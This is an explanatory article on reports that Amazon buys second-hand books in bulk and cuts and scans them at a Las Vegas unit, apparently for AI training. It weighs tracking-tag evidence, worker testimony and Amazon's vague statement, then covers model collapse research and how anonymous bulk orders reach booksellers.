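# Amazon's scanning and destruction of books for AI training

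## The tracked shipment and what it proves

Amazon buys printed books in bulk and sends them to a warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and throw the paper away. Its critics say that many of the books are rare and that Amazon uses the scans to train artificial intelligence. The accusation dates from 17 August 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media published Emanuel Maiberg's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. A bookseller had hidden a tracking device in a large anonymous order, and the device had ended up at the warehouse. The article was also the first public account of VGT3, the Amazon team that does the work. The OECD's *Amazon Destroys Rare Books for AI Training, Raising Copyright and Heritage Concerns* (2026), an entry of the same date in a public log of AI incidents, repeats the accusation in a machine-written summary. The OECD asks readers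 not to treat such entries as its official view.

The evidence supports much of the accusation. The claim about AI, which gave the story its headline, has the least direct evidence, but much of the later coverage treats it as settled.

Training data is the text from which a language model learns to predict and produce language. Destructive scanning, as Fortune (2026) describes it, means cutting the spine off a book, running the pages through a high-speed scanner, and discarding what remains. Scanning or photographing a book page by page preserves it but is much slower. An ISBN is the standard number that identifies an edition of a book, so every copy of an edition has the same one. Most books from before about 1970, when the system came into general use, have no ISBN.

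A rare book is one of which few copies survive or are for sale. An antiquarian book is an old one that people buy for its age, edition or condition as well as its text, so a rare book need not be antiquarian. A book goes out of print when its publisher stops selling it new, but many out-of-print books are still easy to find second-hand. Tech Brew's *Pulp nonfiction* reports one bookseller's example of what the bulk buyers want, *How to Use Corel WordPerfect 1991*, a manual on a niche subject with few copies left. In an NPR radio interview, KMUW's *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (2026), Maiberg said the books in question are mostly self-published works, old product manuals and other titles with small print runs, rather than the first edition of *Oliver Twist* that people picture when they hear "rare book".

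### The order and the route

Maiberg already knew from a lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that at least one AI company bought and cut up books. Then a longtime bookseller got in touch about a run of very large orders. In July 2026, one bookseller told Maiberg that an anonymous buyer had ordered around 1,000 books on Biblio, an online marketplace, according to a passage from the article quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The seller suspected that the buyer was an AI company and agreed to put an Apple AirTag, supplied by 404 Media, inside one of the books.

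An AirTag is a disc about the size of a large coin that sends out a short-range radio signal. It has no GPS receiver, so it relies on nearby Apple phones and tablets to send their own locations to the tag's owner over the internet. Each stop on the route is therefore the location of one of those devices, which is usually accurate enough to identify a building but much less reliable for a room inside it.

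The tagged book set went from California to Milwaukee, Wisconsin, then south to Kenosha, where it stayed for two weeks at a company named Trifinity. It then travelled back west through Colorado Springs and Grand Junction, Colorado, and ended at an Amazon building in north-east Las Vegas with the code LAS8. California borders Nevada, so a shipment bound directly for Las Vegas would have had no reason to go through Wisconsin. The detour suggests that the first delivery address belonged to somebody other than the final user of the books, an arrangement that would also hide the buyer's identity from the seller.

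The tracking tag is the strongest evidence in the story. It gave a physical trace that does not depend on anyone's memory or motives, and it is hard to think of an innocent way for a tag in a second-hand book to end up inside an Amazon warehouse after several weeks on the road. But only one book was tagged. The other 999 or so volumes probably travelled with it, since they were part of the same order, but two weeks in Kenosha left ample time for someone to split the shipment or merge it with others. The trace also does not show who placed the order on Biblio. Amazon may have done so itself, or a dealer or logistics firm may have bought the books and resold them.

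The AirTag tracked only one order. Booksellers in several countries had reported similar orders, and Tech Brew notes that nobody had been able to connect the trend to AI firms with any certainty before the tag arrived in Las Vegas. The experiment links one shipment to Amazon but doesn't show who was behind the other anonymous orders. Amazon is not the only firm to have bought books this way, as Anthropic's earlier programme shows.

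### From the building to VGT3

LAS8 is mainly a print-on-demand site, where Amazon prints single copies of books as customers order them, and it belongs to a larger complex of Amazon sites. A delivery there does not by itself show that a book reached a scanning operation. Maiberg linked the delivery to scanning through a sign on a door and what Amazon employees had written online about a unit called VGT3.

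The employees' posts are more useful than the sign. On a forum for Amazon workers, according to Creative Bloq, one person who worked at VGT3 wrote that "all we do is scan books", and explained that some staff cut the books while others receive them and scan the barcodes. The sign, which 404 Media photographed, is a logo in an entrance window showing a red tyrannosaurus with a book in its claws. It shows only that the name VGT3 belongs to that entrance and that the team there has something to do with books. Tom's Hardware's *Secret tracking device placed in rare book* offers the logo as an answer to anyone who still doubts the facility's purpose, but a cartoon logo is too weak as evidence to settle that.

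Accounts differ on exactly where the book arrived. Willison says it reached "the VGT3 corner" of LAS8, while Creative Bloq places the tag at LAS8 and describes the building as the reported home of VGT3. The second wording is safer, given how AirTags work. The difference matters little in practice, because a print-on-demand business works from digital files and has no obvious use for a thousand assorted second-hand books, while the unit next door takes in such books all day.

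The sources also differ on where the employees described their work. Tom's Hardware has them telling 404 Media about it, as if in interviews, whereas Willison and Creative Bloq describe posts on a forum. Someone chatting to colleagues has no reporter to please, which counts in favour of the posts. But in an interview, a reporter can ask how the employee knows something.

404 Media published the interview on 26 August, nine days after the first article, in *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The site withheld the worker's name because the worker was not authorised to talk to the press. The worker unboxed books, but walked past the rest of the operation to reach the unboxing stations, and described seeing colleagues slice off spines with a machine, images of pages running across the scanner screens, and a large box full of loose sheets. The account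 is specific and first-hand, includes dull details that someone inventing it would probably leave out, and agrees with the forum posts. The evidence that VGT3 cuts and scans books is therefore good, but it is all testimony from anonymous witnesses, and an outsider cannot rule out that the interviewed worker also wrote some of the forum posts.

The tagged book was probably cut up, but this is an inference from how the warehouse treats books in general. An AirTag transmits its location, which doesn't show whether the book was cut, and no one outside Amazon has reported seeing the book after it arrived. Amazon may not cut every book it receives. The worker told 404 Media that staff scan the barcodes of incoming books to find out which ones Amazon needs, and toss duplicates and unwanted titles into separate boxes, supposedly for return to the vendors. The worker doubted that these books were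 returned, since the boxes stood right beside the cutting machines. The tagged book may have ended up in one of those boxes, but an obscure title is less likely than a common one to be a duplicate, and a buyer who ordered it presumably wanted it.

### Amazon's statement

In a one-sentence reply, Amazon told 404 Media that it buys books "through commercial channels" and that they help it create and refine the "products and services" it offers customers.

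In that sentence Amazon confirms that it buys books for some purpose other than resale. It neither admits nor denies that VGT3 exists, that staff there destroy books, that any of the books are rare, or that the text goes into an AI model. "Commercial channels" could cover an anonymous order on Biblio, a pallet from a wholesaler or a library's clearance sale, and "products and services" could equally mean a language model, an e-book shop or a search box.

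The London business newspaper City AM contacted Amazon the following week and received the same sentence word for word. City AM's *Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’* notes that Amazon did not name the products or explicitly confirm that it trains AI models on the scans. As of early December 2026, Amazon appears to have said nothing more in public.

Journalists have nonetheless read the sentence in incompatible ways. In the NPR interview, Maiberg said that Amazon had "confirmed" that VGT3 served to produce AI training data, then quoted Amazon's one-sentence reply as the company's specific wording and called it vague. TWiT.tv's *How AI Companies Are Destroying Rare Books to Train Their Models* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of a podcast interview with Maiberg, treats Amazon's words in one place as compatible with several uses, but its list of takeaways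 says Amazon has confirmed that it uses the data to improve AI. *Amazon Caught Destroying Rare Books to Feed AI* (Pereira, 2026) states that Amazon has not confirmed the purpose, though the investigation points towards AI. Tech Brew qualifies its account of the purpose with "presumably".

The quoted words support the cautious reading rather than "confirmed". An Amazon spokesperson may have said more in conversation than in the written statement, and Maiberg may have been referring to that, but no such remark is on the record. In the same answer, Maiberg also went from describing what Amazon confirmed to saying what "I believe".

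Amazon has not denied destroying the books for AI training, which is weak evidence that it did. A company facing headlines about destroying rare books for AI would benefit from saying that AI had nothing to do with it, if that were true. But Amazon routinely declines to discuss its training data, so we can infer little from its silence here.

### Whether the scans train AI

The company has not admitted to using the books for AI training, so the evidence that it did is circumstantial. Part of that evidence is the pattern of orders. Maiberg told KMUW that the usual customers for such books do not buy on this scale, and that the titles had no common theme. A law-school library might order several books on one legal question, and a seller can guess from the list what the library is working on. Hundreds of unrelated titles suggest a buyer who wants text in general. The most obvious such buyer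 is a language model developer, but anyone building a large digital library would order in the same way.

In a passage that FlowingData quotes from the article, Maiberg connects the scanning of barcodes and ISBNs at VGT3 with a suspicion among booksellers that AI companies are working methodically through the list of all ISBNs to scan every printed book in the world. One bookseller had noticed that the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. This is a reasonable clue that the buyers work from a catalogue, but it is weak evidence about Amazon's purpose. Any warehouse that handles books scans their barcodes, and the worker in the later interview gave an ordinary reason for doing so, which was to weed out duplicates. The same evidence would also fit an operation that wanted every ISBN for a search engine.

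The worker is the only person from inside VGT3 who has spoken about its purpose at any length. Staff at first heard that the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-book readers. The worker doubted this, thinking that publication rights and copyright would get in the way, and then said, "Then I saw it was for AI." The interview does not make clear what the worker saw. It may have been a document or a screen at work, or it may have been 404 Media's own article, which had been online for nine days by then. If it was the article, the testimony is not independent support for it. Earlier in the conversation, the worker recalled asking a colleague what the scanners were for and being told that perhaps even the people who ran them did not know. The worker witnessed the cutting and scanning but seems to have been guessing, like everyone else, about what happens to the files afterwards.

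The Kindle explanation is still worth considering, as are a couple of others. TWiT.tv lists print-on-demand and searchable archives as other possible uses for the scans, and Maiberg told KMUW that he thinks AI training is one of several purposes and was not the reason Amazon set up the facility. The location fits that view, since a scanning unit a short walk from the presses would make sense with or without AI. A business that reprints books on demand needs a digital file for each one, older books often have no file, and the quickest way to make one is to cut up a copy and scan it.

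The mix of books fits poorly with the idea that Amazon was scanning them to sell Kindle editions or reprints. Amazon needs the rights holder's permission to sell either, unless the copyright has expired, so it would buy the particular titles it had cleared. The worker described "literally any kind of book you could think of", including German and Russian books, papers presented to the British Parliament, and whole pallets of Japanese books, many still sealed. The publisher of a brand-new book almost certainly has a digital file already, and a partner with a licence could ask for it. A company that buys sealed copies and cuts them up is more likely to be working without the publisher.

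That leaves a searchable archive and AI training as the uses that best explain such indiscriminate buying, and one set of scans can serve both. Precedent favours training. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of second-hand books under an internal programme called Project Panama, and Fortune reports that it built them into a searchable digital library, which it then used to train its models. This became public because litigation revealed internal documents. There is no comparable memo, court filing or named engineer in Amazon's case. AI training is the most likely main use of the scans today, but this is an inference from Amazon's buying habits, its competitors' conduct and its evident motive.

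Amazon has a clear motive for scanning books, because it develops its own family of AI models, called Nova. City AM counts it among the competitors of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, lists Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2.5 Sonic and Nova Multimodal Embeddings among the current models. Nova 2 Lite is the one that resembles a general chatbot model, since it takes in text, images and video and produces text. Amazon says tens of thousands of companies use Nova.

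Amazon also publishes descriptions of the data it trains these models on, and they do not specifically mention purchased books. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists licensed and proprietary datasets, synthetic datasets (text generated by models), open-source datasets and publicly available content, and adds that some of this may be "rights-protected material". AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a technical summary for customers, lists much the same categories. The "proprietary" category could include scans Amazon made from books it bought, but it could also include many other kinds of data.

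A Stanford University questionnaire is more relevant because it asks how a developer obtains its data. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from December 2025, Amazon names licensing, crawling the web, synthetic generation, and human creation or annotation. It does not mention buying and scanning printed books, although the form has a category for other methods. The omission is weak evidence against the accusation, at least for the models Amazon had released by then, because Amazon disclosed little else about its data. It scored zero on the questions about its public datasets, its licensed sources, the size of its training data and the subjects the data cover. It told Stanford that it does not disclose its list of training datasets, and the only licensing partner it named was the *New York Times*. Amazon may not have been using scanned books for Nova at the time, or it may have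 counted them under another heading or left them out.

Another possible source of evidence is the summary of training content that the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Amazon last updated its summary for Nova 2 Lite on 27 July 2026, the same month as the Biblio order. A week later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the summary in *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) and gave it a C+ for both transparency (about 72%) and usefulness (about 62%). The group's main complaints were that Amazon had not listed the large public datasets it used and that its descriptions were too general to meet the standard the official template encourages. With descriptions this general, the lack of any mention of scanned books would not show that Amazon hadn't trained on them.

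Amazon released Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, about seven months before the bookseller hid the AirTag, so the tagged book cannot have been in the training data for the version released that day. Books that passed through VGT3 earlier could have been, but nobody has reported when scanning there began.

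## Why AI developers want printed books

Amazon has not said why it would buy printed books when so much text is free on the web. The usual explanations are that much printed text never went online, that books are better written and organised than web pages, and that books printed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 contain almost no AI-written text. ISBNdb, a company that finds printed books for AI developers, advertises the books as "dense, edited, authoritative", according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. A sales pitch is weak evidence of what helps a model, but researchers have tested most of these claims.

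### Text that is not online

In the podcast interview that TWiT.tv summarised, Maiberg said that AI companies had already trained on the open web, articles and e-books, and needed fresh human writing to keep improving. This overstates how much of the available text they have used. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about one quadrillion tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, are available for training. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5% of that. Much of the rest is probably repetitive or badly written, so a developer could run short of good text long before using all the text available.

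Much printed text is hard to get in digital form, though. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006, but Harvard did not publish the text as a dataset until 2025. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes the dataset's 983,004 volumes, which are believed to be out of copyright. The initial licence excludes commercial use. About 60% of the wider collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so it is little help to developers who want newer material, such as a software manual from 1991. Developers could once get newer titles from Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that circulated online, but according to *Stacked from One* (2026), every online source of it disappeared after allegations of copyright infringement.

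Text from outside the web also seems to help because it differs from web text. *Meta-rater* (2025) restricted a model's training text to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the model's scores fell in all three categories of task, most of all in commonsense reasoning. The experiment supports using varied sources in general and did not isolate the effect of books.

### How much text a million books would add

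One million books of 100,000 words each would contain 100 billion words. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.75 English words per token. At that ratio, the books would provide about 133 billion tokens, or 0.9% of Llama 3's training set.

The assumed length is a guess, but counts are available for two large collections. Harvard's public-domain volumes contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each. The National Library of Norway supplied 492,281 copyrighted books for a 2024 study by de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Those books contain 18.1 billion words, or about 37,000 each.

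| Basis | Tokens per book | Tokens in a million books | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 100,000 words | 133,000 | 133 billion | 0.9% |
| Harvard volumes (Cargnelutti and colleagues) | 246,000 | 246 billion | 1.6% |
| Norwegian books (de la Rosa and colleagues) | 49,000 | 49 billion | 0.3% |

The Norwegian row uses the English conversion, so it is a rougher estimate than the others. Token counts also depend on the software that splits the text. The full Harvard collection is 248 billion tokens with the splitter for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 311 billion with the one for Mistral's Mixtral. On every count, a million books would still make up less than 2% of a training set from 2024, and newer sets are probably larger.

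At 100,000 words each, the roughly 1,000 books in the order that 404 Media tracked would supply about 133 million tokens, or about nine millionths of Llama 3's training data. Matching that total would take more than 110 million such books. The purchases add too little text to be worthwhile for volume alone, so they make sense as training data only if a token from a book is much more useful than a token from the web, either because the writing is better or because the material is new to the model.

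A small amount of text can have a large effect if developers use it at the right time. Many developers follow the main stage of training with mid-training, a shorter stage that uses a more selective mix of text. Tao and colleagues used a mix of 200 billion tokens, of which 16 billion (8%) came from books. A million books of 100,000 words each would supply about eight times that many book tokens.

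### Length, editing and organisation

Some of the measured evidence that books improve models comes from the loss of Books3. *Stacked from One* compares models whose additional training included the collection with models trained without it, and finds that those without it were worse at predicting text. The paper suggests that the books' clear structure and expert writing made the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate those qualities from the books' subject matter. One of the test sets also consisted of old books, which gives models trained on books an advantage.

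The Norwegian study is a more direct test. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared a base set of 40 billion words with an extended set of 82 billion, which added copyrighted books and newspapers. They then trained the base model further on nine different selections, such as non-fiction alone or translated books alone, to see which material mattered. Across 28 tasks in Norwegian, books and newspapers tended to improve the models, though fiction seemed to make them worse. The tasks included translation, summarising and factual questions, which may not measure whatever a model gains from novels.

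Tao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent and Peking University, tested the effect of organisation separately. They had a model write 686,000 textbooks based on passages from existing training text. They then trained one model on the complete textbooks and another on the same text with each section as a separate document. The model trained on complete textbooks scored an average of 1.02 points higher across 28 benchmarks. Joining sections from different books into documents of the same length did not produce a similar gain. A model therefore benefits from a planned sequence of related sections, which real books have and most web pages lack.

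The same experiment also gives developers a reason not to buy books. Tao and colleagues trained another model on the real books originally in the mix, and it scored 1.09 points lower than the one trained on AI-written textbooks. The comparison was loose, because the two sets of books did not cover the same subjects and many of the benchmarks resemble school or university exams, for which textbooks are good preparation. Still, a developer looking for well-organised text can get much of that organisation from a model.

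Editing is an even weaker explanation for buying the self-published works and old product manuals that Maiberg described. A self-published book may never have had an editor, and hardly any product manuals have gone through peer review, which ISBNdb also cites as an advantage of books. These titles are attractive mainly because they contain information that is hard to find elsewhere.

### AI-written text on the web

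Good evidence shows that the web is filling up with AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It used AI-detection software and corrected the results for the software's known errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

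The AI text is unevenly spread, however. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Government and university sites also had less AI text than commercial ones. A developer can therefore avoid much of it by choosing sites carefully, without buying printed books.

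Developers can also avoid chatbot text by using older copies of the web. Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022 are as free of it as books printed in the same years, and they are already digital. A print date before late 2022 is a convenient guarantee that a book contains no chatbot text, but it is useful only if the developer does not already have the book's text.

### How model collapse works

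Press accounts often link the purchases to model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models repeatedly on text generated by earlier models. *Old books are now prime AI training data* (Toohey, 2026), a short article on the website Boing Boing, presents model collapse as the reason AI companies seek old books.

The process starts when a model leaves out rare words by chance. Suppose that a word makes up one in every million words of human text, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes a million words, there is a 37% chance that it won't use the word at all. A second model trained only on that output would never see the word and could not pass it on to a third. Each round of training puts the surviving rare words at risk again. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated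 that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. The same reasoning applies to rare facts and unusual styles.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of error that real models make in addition to those caused by random sampling. A model may be too simple to represent the pattern in its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best version of a model that could have represented the pattern. These errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next. In early collapse, a model loses rare material but still handles common material well, so the damage is easy to miss. In late collapse, its output varies little and barely resembles the original human text.

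*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the data for each round of training as a mixture of text from the latest model, with share λ, and human text, with share 1 − λ. When λ is 1, every round uses only model-written text, and collapse is inevitable. Researchers disagree about what happens when some human text remains, as it does for real developers.

### The experiments and the replies

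Shumailov and colleagues published their experiment in *Nature* in July 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. They measured the results by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The first model, trained on real articles, had a perplexity of 34. Later generations trained without any original text scored 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

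In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, and performance fell only slightly. Most popular accounts leave out this version, although it is closer to how developers train models.

An earlier version of the paper had circulated since 2023, so a reply was out before *Nature* published it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers do not throw away their old data whenever they train a new model. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories and found that errors grew with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. They also proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that if data accumulate, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

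The experiment also has limits. Its largest language model had 125 million parameters, and OpenAI's models had written the "real" stories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested image models, where adding to the data slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces kept their main features but seemed to lose details such as glasses, the kind of loss that occurs in early collapse.

Later research has mostly narrowed the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 reply, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Some researchers counted any increase in error as collapse, while others counted only error that grew without limit, so they could disagree about the same graph. Schaeffer and colleagues judged a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions, but expected models to lose some rare material. *When Models Don't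 Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain standard mathematical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of human text shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast, though the examples that show this are artificial.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites the most pessimistic result, a proof that a model can stop improving with more data if as little as 0.1% of its training data is model-written. Models have kept improving since the web passed that level several years ago, which suggests that the result does not describe current practice well. But developers filter what they collect, so the share of AI text in their training sets is not the same as the share on the web.

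### How much new human text developers need

Developers now add model-written text to their training data on purpose. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when this helps (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). The best results came from a mixture of one third web pages rewritten by a model and two thirds ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on this mixture reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages brought no such gain. Model-written textbooks generated from a few keywords did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one round of training on model-written text, so it could not show what effects build up over several rounds.

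The textbooks generated by Kang and colleagues did badly while those generated by Tao and colleagues did well, most likely because Kang's team gave the model keywords or an outline and Tao's team gave it passages to work from. A small amount of human text can therefore yield a lot of useful training data if a model rewrites it many times.

An experiment by the AI company PleIAs and several universities shows how much training data can be generated from a small amount of text. In *It's All Training* (2026), the researchers generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small amount of other material. The source text came to about 80 million tokens, as much as 600 books of 100,000 words each. A model with 600 million parameters trained on the generated text beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and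 the other on educational documents from the web, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. But it scored well below a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba on tests of broad knowledge, which the researchers attribute to their narrow choice of sources. The models that generated the text had also been trained on far more human writing than those 80 million tokens.

Developers can get more training data from the human text they have by using a model to rewrite it, but this adds no facts that were missing from the sources. This is the best argument for buying obscure books. A thousand unfamiliar titles could supply more new information than billions of additional tokens about subjects the web already covers, and a model could rewrite each title in dozens of ways. No published experiment has measured the benefit of adding rare books in particular, so the argument is plausible but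 unproven.

Model collapse explains much less of the buying than the headlines suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy as keeping real human text in the training data, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers collected plenty of it before AI text was common. A million more books would add only about 1% to that stock. Amazon also lists synthetic text among the sources for its Nova models, so it is not trying to keep out all model-written text. The fear of collapse may make developers value rare human writing more, since models lose rare material first. But developers would have reason to buy an out-of-print manual even if the web contained no AI text, because a model cannot learn the manual's contents from data that do not include them.

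## How the books are bought without naming the buyer

A company that wants one copy each of many thousands of out-of-print titles has to buy them from second-hand shops around the world rather than from publishers. Many of these shops sell through a few large websites such as Alibris, Biblio and AbeBooks. Amazon has owned AbeBooks since 2008 and also lets second-hand dealers sell on its main site. Through these sites, a buyer can order from thousands of shops without dealing with any of them directly.

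The Oregon bookseller Scott Brown writes in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that Anthropic bought most of its books from very large second-hand dealers such as Better World Books, World of Books and Thrift Books. Brown thinks demand from AI companies outgrew those dealers in the second half of 2025 and then spread to other booksellers, including small shops.

### From the shop to the sorting warehouse

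When one of these orders arrives, the website lists the books to send but doesn't name the buyer. The seller mails the books to the website's warehouse, where staff sort and forward them, as 404 Media explained in its August report.

Sometimes the website doesn't know where the books go either. Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Used Books in Troy, New York, asked Alibris about a sudden run of orders in spring 2026. Alibris said they came from a new client and, when she pressed, admitted that it did not know where the books ended up (Edwards, 2026, *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*). A freight company can also withhold the destination. David Tobin of Walden Books in north London sent books to a forwarding agent in Canada, near Detroit, and said the agent had some kind of non-disclosure agreement and would not name the destination (Bright, *Second hand bookdealers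 report boom in titles ‘nobody wanted' to feed A.I*).

Universities and libraries buy books in a similar way. According to Washingtonian's *Are AI Companies Buying Books From DC Stores to Destroy Them?* (2026), an institution can give a bookselling site a list of titles, and the site orders the books on its behalf and has the shops ship them to a warehouse. An anonymous order shipped to a warehouse therefore doesn't prove that the buyer is an AI company.

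Sellers have learned more from tracking devices than from the websites. In late June and early July 2026, a seller in the Pacific Northwest hid credit-card-sized trackers behind the dust-jacket flaps of books in two shipments. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from August, gives both routes. One book went to an Alibris warehouse in Ohio and then to an industrial complex in Addison, Illinois, whose address matches that of a company with a large book-scanning business. The other went to a warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, then to a junction in northern Las Vegas with at least two Amazon buildings, and finally to Mexicali in Mexico. The seller could not determine the exact address there, but a map of the spot shows a large recycled-paper plant.

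404 Media's AirTag had also stopped in Kenosha on its way to Amazon in Las Vegas. Two sellers using different trackers found much the same path, so the AirTag's route was probably not a fluke. The stop in Mexicali suggests that somebody sent at least the book's cover, which held the tracker, for recycling. The book that went to Illinois may have been for a different buyer, since a scanning company can work for many clients.

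### What made sellers suspicious

The first oddity was the mix of subjects. James Payne, a rare-book dealer in Brooklyn, sold *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy* and *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*, which even he thought obscure. Mike Floreani, a Texas divorce lawyer who sells books online, described orders to the *Journal* that included a textbook on Russia's post-Soviet economy, a Victorian novel, and a book about a Swedish comedy team popular in the 1960s.

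Two booksellers in County Galway, MW Books and Kennys, received similarly jumbled orders. *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) lists subjects including eighteenth-century African farm implements, the history of Connemara and, again, marriage litigation in medieval England. If shops in Brooklyn and Galway both sold the same book on medieval marriage litigation, either more than one buyer wanted it or a single buyer was careless about duplicates.

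The buyers did not seem to care about price either. DuPont raised her prices by 10%, and the orders kept coming. Tobin described "a very expensive way to buy books", in which his buyers ordered them one at a time, paid postage on each, and never claimed the discount that bookselling sites give to dealers.

The buyers may pay some attention to price, though. One of the four books that Brown believes he sold to AI companies was a first edition of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, a children's book in a series created by Dr. Seuss. His copy, listed at $150, was the cheapest on AbeBooks. Software that finds the cheapest copy of each title and buys it, whatever the price, would explain both Brown's sale and DuPont's experience. If the software selects books only for their text and ignores signatures, that would also explain why DuPont's orders, otherwise mostly obscure academic texts, included a signed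 book of poems by Larry Levis.

DuPont's orders came from "Green Parrot Project", "Blue Finch Project" and "Scan PB", and other sellers received orders from a "Red Sparrow Project". Brown received an order with "SCAN" in the shipping name. DuPont thought the buyers were hiding the final destination by splitting their purchases into single-book orders, which wasted a lot of packaging. No reporter appears to have connected any of the bird names to a company, and one buyer could be using all of them.

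### Working through the ISBN list

The dates of the books fit the booksellers' theory that AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs. At Second Story Books, which has several shops in the Washington area, almost all the books in the bulk orders dated from the 1970s to the 2020s. An older text can have an ISBN if it has been reprinted since 1970, so a Victorian novel in an order does not count against the theory.

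A buyer would start with a database of ISBNs, remove the editions it has already scanned, and use software to search bookselling sites for the rest and order a copy of each edition it finds. Workers would weed out duplicates when the books arrive, and the next round of orders would cover whatever is still missing. Each bookseller would see orders only for the listed books it has in stock, so the selection would look random.

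Court papers show that Anthropic defined its target in roughly this way. According to Brown, the company's lawyers insisted that "book" meant a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN, which Brown read as a limit on its stated aim of scanning every book in the world. Orders to DuPont stopped after about two months, as they would if a buyer had taken everything it needed from her stock or had run out of money.

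But any large buyer would find it easiest to order by ISBN, and at least two kinds of buyer other than AI companies could leave the same pattern.

Sellers told 404 Media that these buyers, unlike libraries and universities, did not care about price. That makes it less likely that the buyer was a university stocking a new library, which might also order thousands of academic books through a website's staff. Robert Harper, who sells books online from Hyattsville, Maryland, told Washingtonian that large university orders had tapered off amid funding cuts.

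A large dealer might instead be trying to corner the market in obscure titles. *Is Amazon Facilitating AI Destruction of Books?* (Steiner, 2026) quotes a bookseller who proposed this on Reddit. A dealer who owns the only three copies of a title for sale will sell to the rare customer who wants it, and such sales might add up across 100,000 titles. The bookseller admitted that the plan "doesn't make the most sense". It ties up money in books that may take decades to sell, and paying full price for them leaves little profit. This explanation would also be easy to check, because the dealer would have to list the books for sale again.

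AI training remains the best explanation for most of the orders, and some of the evidence comes from outside the second-hand trade. Publishers Weekly's *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies* (2026) reports that Ingram, a large American book wholesaler, wrote to its client publishers in January 2026 about a "growing trend" of AI companies buying printed books to scan. A wholesaler is more likely than a small shop to know who its customers are, so Ingram's account is stronger evidence than a bookseller's guess. Elon Musk also wrote on X that he had asked the AI team at SpaceX, his rocket company, to keep any rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way" instead of cutting off the spines. His request suggests that the team had books to scan, although SpaceX did not respond when the *Journal* asked for more information.

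### What the orders have been worth

The money has been substantial for some shops and trivial for others. The figures below are the sellers' own. The figure for Stuart Manley, founder of Barter Books in England, is from a BBC interview summarised in Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales*.

| Seller | What the bulk orders brought in | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica DuPont, New York State | About $38,000 in two months, after commission | Edwards |
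| Robert Harper, Maryland | $30,000 to $50,000 between January and August 2026 | Washingtonian |
| James Payne, Brooklyn | Revenue roughly double that of a year earlier | Dow Jones |
| Mike Floreani, Texas | Record sales in three successive months | Dow Jones |
| Stuart Manley, England | As much from one order as in a normal week | Gizmodo |
| Scott Brown, Oregon | $439 from four books, before commission | Brown |

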